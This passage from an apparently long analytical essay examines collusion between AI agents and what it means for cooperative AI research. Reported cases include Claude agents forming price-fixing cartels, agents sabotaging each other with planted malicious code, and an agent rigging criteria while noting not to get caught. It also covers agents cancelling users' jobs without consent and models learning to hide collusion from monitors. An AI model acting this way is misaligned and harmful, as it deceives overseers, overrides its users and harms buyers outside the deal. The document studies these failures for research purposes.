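Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning sellers, by contrast, lose most of their profit gain when they meet a new partner. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) paired sellers that had trained with different partners, and profits fell to about the competitive level and stayed there. If the sellers kept learning, much of the collusion came back, but this took too long to be practical in a real market.

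Eschenbaum and colleagues found that even pairs that had settled on the same high price punished price cuts in different ways, so a seller from one pair could not interpret the responses of a seller from another. The language model agents had learned that they could accept without the log, which was much simpler and worked with any partner.

The two games have different incentives, so the comparison does not show that collusion between language models is always more persistent. Cahyono also ran a small trial in which GPT-6-Luna agents set prices in the logit market. In the three markets that became collusive, both sellers stayed within the collusive price range in all 30 periods if neither was replaced, but in only 9 of 30 after a newcomer replaced one of them. However, competition did not return. Newcomers opened with prices above the monopoly level, so the trial provides little evidence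 about whether the remaining sellers would have kept colluding.

### Failures that only look like collusion

Two reviewers can approve the same faulty work simply because they make the same mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces random error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts would.

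*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike when models come from the same company or share an architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes become more similar as models improve, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. A group of AI critics could therefore all miss the same flaw without cooperating.

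Agents may also fail to act because each treats a problem as someone else's job, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Anthropic model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

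With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. With two less capable models, the gap was about 1 to 5 points. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

The teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program, notice that it endangered patients, or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the single agents' advantage. The evidence for diffusion of responsibility was weaker in the news task, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

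The agents had a common goal and no reason to protect each other, so this was not collusion. Each coder mostly kept to the part of the program the manager had assigned. Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when their instructions stressed safety. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

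A company could find out which problem it has by giving the same faulty work to a new reviewer working alone. If that reviewer also approves the work, the likely cause is a shared error. If the reviewer rejects the work when alone but approves it as a new member of a team, diffusion of responsibility is more likely. If only reviewers with a long shared history approve it, they may have learned to collude.

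The remedies can conflict. Drexler would add separate critics, but each critic might then take less responsibility for acting. A safety lead that can change any part of the program solves that problem but checks some of its own work.

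## What collusion implies for cooperative AI research

A company may want its reviewing agent to stay independent of its coding agent, but also want both to share a computing budget sensibly with fifty other agents. Research that makes agents better at cooperating could help them share the budget but weaken the review. Cooperative AI researchers have known about this conflict from the start, though they have only recently treated collusion as a separate problem.

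### The case for the field

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set the field's agenda. Its examples of cooperation problems range from cars merging in heavy traffic to countries preparing for a pandemic. In each case everyone could gain by cooperating, but the parties may misread each other, fail to communicate or have no reason to trust each other's promises. The paper proposes building four capacities to overcome these obstacles. In the table, the driving examples come from the paper, and the last column applies each capacity to pricing.

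| Capacity | Example on the road | Possible use by colluding sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Realising that a pedestrian looking at a phone may not have seen the car | Foreseeing that a rival will respond to a price cut |
| Communication | Warning the cars behind about debris | Inviting a rival to follow a price rise |
| Commitment | Promising to move along if another car makes room | Making a threat of retaliation believable |
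| Institutions | A navigation app that improves traffic for all drivers | A vendor that recommends prices to all competitors |

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged three kinds of harm. Cooperation can hurt people outside the group or undermine useful competition, and here they cited the Q-learning pricing experiment by Calvano and colleagues. Skills for cooperation can also serve coercion, since a promise and a threat both depend on the ability to commit. Finally, cooperation often relies on punishment and on competition between groups, so it may be hard to train agents to cooperate without also training them to punish and compete.

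Even so, they proposed as a starting hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability tend to benefit society. They gave three reasons. Cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect and probably smaller. Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train, but gains in cooperative skill add up. And in both biology and history, large cooperative structures seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

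### Collusion as a separate failure

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues classify failures by what people want from the agents and how far the agents' goals overlap. Agents miscoordinate if they share a goal but fail to work together. They are in conflict if their goals differ and they miss an outcome that would have been better for all. They collude if they cooperate where people wanted them to compete. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating, but warn that conflict and collusion could get worse.

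Hammond and colleagues present their attention to undesirable cooperation as a departure from earlier agendas. This is a little unfair to Dafoe and colleagues, who had a section on it. The real change is that Hammond and colleagues treat collusion as something researchers should learn to detect and prevent, rather than as a possible side effect of cooperative AI research.

However, several of the remedies the report suggests for conflict would also make collusion easier. One is to have agents care more about future rewards, and the Q-learning sellers' profit gain rose steadily over most of the range as they became more patient. Another is to give agents ways to make credible commitments. A third is for agents to reason that a similar agent will probably make the same choice they do. Two copies of one model that reasoned this way about prices could each settle on 1.92, their best shared price,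 without threats or a memory of past prices, even if they met only once.

### The challenge in three premises

The case against treating cooperation between agents as a good in itself can be put as follows.

1. Research on cooperation makes agents better at reciprocating, committing themselves and predicting each other.
2. These abilities serve any group of agents that has them, whoever is left out.
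3. Some institutions protect people by keeping agents rivals.

It follows that cooperation between agents is not good in itself, and that research which makes it easier can harm people outside the group.

One objection to the first premise is that agents will acquire these abilities anyway. *Cooperative AI* is an introductory post by a staff member at the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds the field. It concedes that the abilities are potentially dangerous, but argues that others are already developing them and that the field's job is to study them and steer their use. The pricing experiments support the objection, since Q-learning agents learned to punish price cuts without help from cooperation research.

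Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes Claude models forming illegal cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. The cartels therefore seem to have come from preparing agents for competition.

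This objection reduces the field's responsibility but doesn't remove it. Anderson also reports that OpenAI believes training its agents to work under an orchestrating agent made them more deferential to other agents, and that this played an important part in the Hugging Face incident. Moreover, the Cooperative AI Foundation prefers to fund work that would not happen without its support. The better it finds such work, the less it can argue that the resulting abilities would have appeared anyway.

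The second premise conflicts with the hypothesis that widely shared cooperative ability is beneficial. If buyers also had capable agents, they could bargain as a group instead of paying the sellers' price. But the pricing example is a counterexample to the claim that harm to outsiders is usually smaller than the direct gain, because at the monopoly price the sellers gain 0.229 and the buyers lose 0.388.

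Including buyers in the bargaining would only partly repair the harm from collusion, because they would still get less than the 0.715 that ordinary competition gives them without any bargaining. The market's total surplus is largest, at 1.176, when both products sell at cost. Buyers and sellers could agree on that price, with buyers paying sellers a fixed fee, and both sides would do better than at the monopoly price, where the total is 1.002. However, sellers that can collude would not accept less than the 0.675 they earn together at the monopoly price, which leaves buyers with at most 0.501. Even if buyers could threaten a complete boycott and the two sides split the total equally, buyers would get 0.588.

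The hypothesis also assumes that outsiders will gain the same abilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that it would be rational for two AI systems far more capable than people to collude at humans' expense if this helped them achieve their goals. If AI systems were that capable, these abilities would be very unevenly distributed.

A critic of the third premise could reply that protecting rivalry is a job for institutions, not for those who build agents. Societies ban bid-rigging rather than trying to make bidders worse at cooperating. But competition law mostly depends on finding an agreement, and separate learning programs can keep prices high without one. Some arrangements, such as AI systems that check each other's work, also have no regulator.

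The argument seems sound, but it does not show that cooperation research does more harm than good. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds the field, accepts much of the argument. At its 2022 seminar *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that the foundation should favour skills that reliably raise social welfare over skills that are dangerously dual-use. They called this "differential progress" and said researchers would need to measure it.

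### What a cooperation score rewards

Tests of cooperation usually measure the players' own payoffs. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas and reported average payoffs, among other measures. In one of these, the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower of the two prices, but the player who named it gets $2 extra and the other gets $2 less. Undercutting the other player by a dollar earns more than matching them at any price above $2, so careful reasoning leads both players to $2. The average payoff is highest when both stay at $5.

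In the Traveller's Dilemma, two travellers claim compensation from an airline for identical lost luggage. The airline pays $10 in total if they "cooperate" and $4 if they don't, but the game's payoffs don't include the airline's loss. If the players were sellers, the same scoring would reward them for overcharging their customers.

Tewolde and colleagues also tested four mechanisms that help self-interested players cooperate: repeated play, reputation, a mediator that chooses on the players' behalf, and contracts with payments between players. They prove that if all players prefer some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism can make that outcome's payoffs an equilibrium. The proof covers any game with finitely many actions, so it applies to sellers who choose from a list of prices. A contract could make a seller pay its rival 0.08 for cutting its price below 1.92,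 more than the 0.074 the cut brings in. A mediator could run a price-fixing scheme by charging 1.92 for both sellers if both delegate their pricing, and 1.47 for the one that delegates if the other refuses.

Contracts and mediation were the most effective mechanisms among capable models. Repeated play worked much less well when players kept meeting new partners, as it did for the Q-learning sellers. *CoopEval* acknowledges in its impact statement that such cooperation can be collusion, but the scores do not distinguish collusion from other cooperation.

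Calvano and colleagues' agents achieved a profit gain of 85 percent. Profit gain would also be a natural way to score cooperation, and a benchmark that used it and left out the buyers would give these sellers 85 out of 100. This is an inference from the formula, since Calvano and colleagues were measuring collusion and nobody has entered their agents in a cooperation benchmark. If the benchmark counted the buyers, the agents' outcome would rank below competition. At 1.78, a typical price for these agents, the two sellers together gain 0.20 compared with competition, and the buyers lose 0.27.

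Such scores could affect which agents people trust. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) argues that certifying agents for economic interaction on capability benchmarks would miss "the dimension that matters most", which is whether an agent cooperates, builds trust and sustains relationships over time. That is good advice for choosing an agent to manage a joint venture, but being good at sustaining relationships with competitors would be a reason not to certify a seller's pricing agent, because it could use them to collude on prices.

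The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, which describes research the foundation wants to fund, addresses part of this problem. It favours metrics that separate desirable from undesirable uses of an ability, and distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. The second distinction is not enough. Q-learning sellers, for example, have a strong tendency to cooperate, and the harm depends on where they do so.

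### When agents cooperate too little

Cooperation research is still necessary, because agents that act for different people often leave all of them worse off. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single agent, the coordinator, serve everyone. The separate agents could send each other messages. No user's request was difficult on its own, but the users shared a scarce resource. The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible result with Claude Opus 5.

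| Shared resource | Measure of success | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of completed jobs | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for merging code | Value of merged changes | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen and displaced patient rebooked | 71% | 84% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

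The reasons varied. When agents shared a computing budget, many never acted. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did act fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, agents often confirmed an order before another agent's message had reached them. More communication did not always help. Opus 5 agents did better at the clinic with only the shared calendar and patient notes than when they could also send messages (81 percent against 70 percent in the runs compared).

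A higher group score did not always mean better conduct. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

Other studies have found similar failures. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) examines language model agents that fail to help each other even when they lose nothing by helping. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave groups of nine agents a task with eight jobs to complete. Groups using the model Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, but fell to 5.1 when all nine received the same number. The agents seem to have needed a reason to choose differently from each other.

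This evidence supports the field's claim that cooperation failures are common and serious, but it gives less support for building the abilities that sellers could misuse. Paliskara and colleagues improved the teams' results with a team leader, clearer instructions and a check that made agents read their messages before confirming an order. At the clinic, one set of instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 71 to 95 percent, well above the coordinator's. None of these remedies made the agents better at reciprocating or at threatening each other.

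The coordinator is also a poor model for markets. A single agent can fill a calendar well for all patients because nobody depends on the patients being rivals. But buyers depend on sellers competing, so if a single agent set prices for all sellers just as effectively, buyers would pay the monopoly price.

### Anthropic's experiments with Claude agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents fixing prices in one test and sabotaging each other in another. Only the price-fixing test concerned too much cooperation.

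In the pricing test, three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but competing sellers of identical goods would also match prices, close to the wholesale cost of 10. Matching is evidence of collusion only if the shared price was well above 10.

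The sabotage came from a test that gave three copies of one model incompatible goals. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first about the others. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down competing processes, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work.

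This conflict was a failure to cooperate, and the models that were better at cooperating ended it. Runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98 percent of the time, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide.

However, a truce can come at a principal's expense. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers gave up the task their users had set them. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to get caught. A benchmark that counted truces would score that run as a complete success.

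Claude agents also failed by cooperating too little, unlike the price-fixers. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they all defected at the same time and ruined their own rewards. In another test, agents sharing a job queue sent it 2.4 million requests in one run, and the system accepted 117. Making all these agents more cooperative would have helped with the queue but made the price-fixing worse.

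### Counting the people left out

The most direct response is for researchers to also measure how cooperation affects outsiders. The clinic test above partly does this, because an agent succeeds only if the patient who lost an appointment gets a new one.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) presents a benchmark built around such effects. Agents with separate tasks worked on shared files, and a reviewer had to approve any change an agent needed in a file it did not own. When the reviewer was unavailable, the file's owner could make the change as a favour. Such favours occurred in 58.8 percent of runs across four models. In some tasks, one way of helping would damage the work of an absent team, though a safe way always existed. In those tasks, 43.7 percent of completed favours harmed that team. By default the agents did not know about the harm, so the result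 shows careless helpfulness, not a willingness to hurt others.

Choudhury and colleagues have proposed but not tested a rule that would let an agent help outside its own task only after a reliable check shows that the help would not leave anyone other than the recipient worse off. The rule suits shared files better than markets, because a seller that sets its own price is acting within its task, which the rule leaves unrestricted. Extending the rule to prices would ban price cuts, because they harm competitors.

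Agents in markets would therefore have to weigh one party's loss against another's gain. Suppose two pricing agents cooperate fully but maximise the sellers' profit plus w times the buyers' surplus. The condition for the monopoly price then becomes

p = c + μ(1 − w)/(1 − 2q).

The price falls to the competitive level of 1.473 only if w is about 0.89, which means the agents value a euro for buyers almost as highly as a euro for their owners. Competing agents reach the same price with w at zero, so markets can work even when sellers care nothing for their customers. Few firms would choose an agent with w at 0.89, so counting outsiders is more practical as a way to score agents than as a goal to give them.

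### Favouring some abilities over others

Differential progress would improve agents' ability to cooperate more than their ability to collude. Dafoe and colleagues suggested several abilities that might favour cooperation. Cheap talk, meaning messages that take no resources to send and bind nobody, might do so because an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. They also suggested trusted mediators, reputation systems, and contracts that bind several parties instead of one.

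These abilities were chosen as more useful for cooperation than for coercion, but collusion is a different problem because it harms people outside the deal. An agent can protect itself from threats by ignoring messages, but that does not protect buyers from sellers who coordinate in private. When Anthropic's pricing agents had a private channel for cheap talk, they agreed on minimum prices within three rounds. Contracts and mediators could also hold a cartel together, since they protect the parties to a deal from each other but do not protect anyone else.

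Some aids to cooperation are probably safer than others. Giving each agent a different number helped groups share out work, and it would not help sellers keep prices high, since any seller could still undercut a rival. But it could help a bidding ring decide whose turn it was to win. The Cooperative AI Foundation treats whether differential development is possible as an open research question, and the evidence so far suggests that the setting matters more than the ability.

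### Agents that follow competition rules

Developers could also train agents to obey the rules that already apply to people. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) classifies the methods human institutions use against collusion and matches them with measures for AI agents. The simplest rule would be never to discuss prices with a competitor. Following it would have prevented the explicit agreements in Anthropic's test.

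Collusion by agents that only watch each other's prices is lawful, so preventing it would require an agent to follow a stricter rule than its owner does, such as never answering a rival's small price cut with a much larger one. This would cost the owner money. In the pricing example, a seller whose agent competes earns a third less than it could by colluding. A firm could switch to an agent without the rule, so the rule would work best if all major developers adopted it or the law required it.

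Training may prevent collusion more reliably than prompting. Instructions not to collude have had inconsistent effects in experiments, while the cartels in Vending-Bench Arena disappeared after Anthropic changed what it trained the model on. But that is one developer's result in one simulated market, and Anderson warns that models under pressure to earn high rewards may learn to hide collusion from monitoring systems.

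### Testing when an agent should refuse

Researchers could also test whether an agent knows when not to cooperate. The two farmers with a shared ditch and the two sellers face the same payoffs, so researchers could give an agent both situations and change only the description. The score would be the share of rounds in which the agent cooperates on the ditch minus the share in which it keeps prices high.

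Agents that always cooperate or always defect would score zero. Q-learning agents would also score about zero, because they see only payoffs and past actions, which are the same in both cases. A language model reads the description and could in principle score 100. Anthropic's agents colluded on prices and fought over a shared program, which suggests that current models would score well below 100.

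Developers do little testing of this kind. According to Anderson, Vending-Bench Arena is the only multi-agent evaluation in the documents that developers publish with new models, apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

Such a test should score agents' actions rather than what they write about them. It should also include less obvious cases, such as the buyers' pool that becomes a bidding ring once the seller starts an auction. An agent that has only learned to avoid the word "price-fixing" would probably miss the change. Separate cases should test whether an agent monitors other agents, even when a colleague asks it to overlook a mistake and refusing slows the whole team's work.
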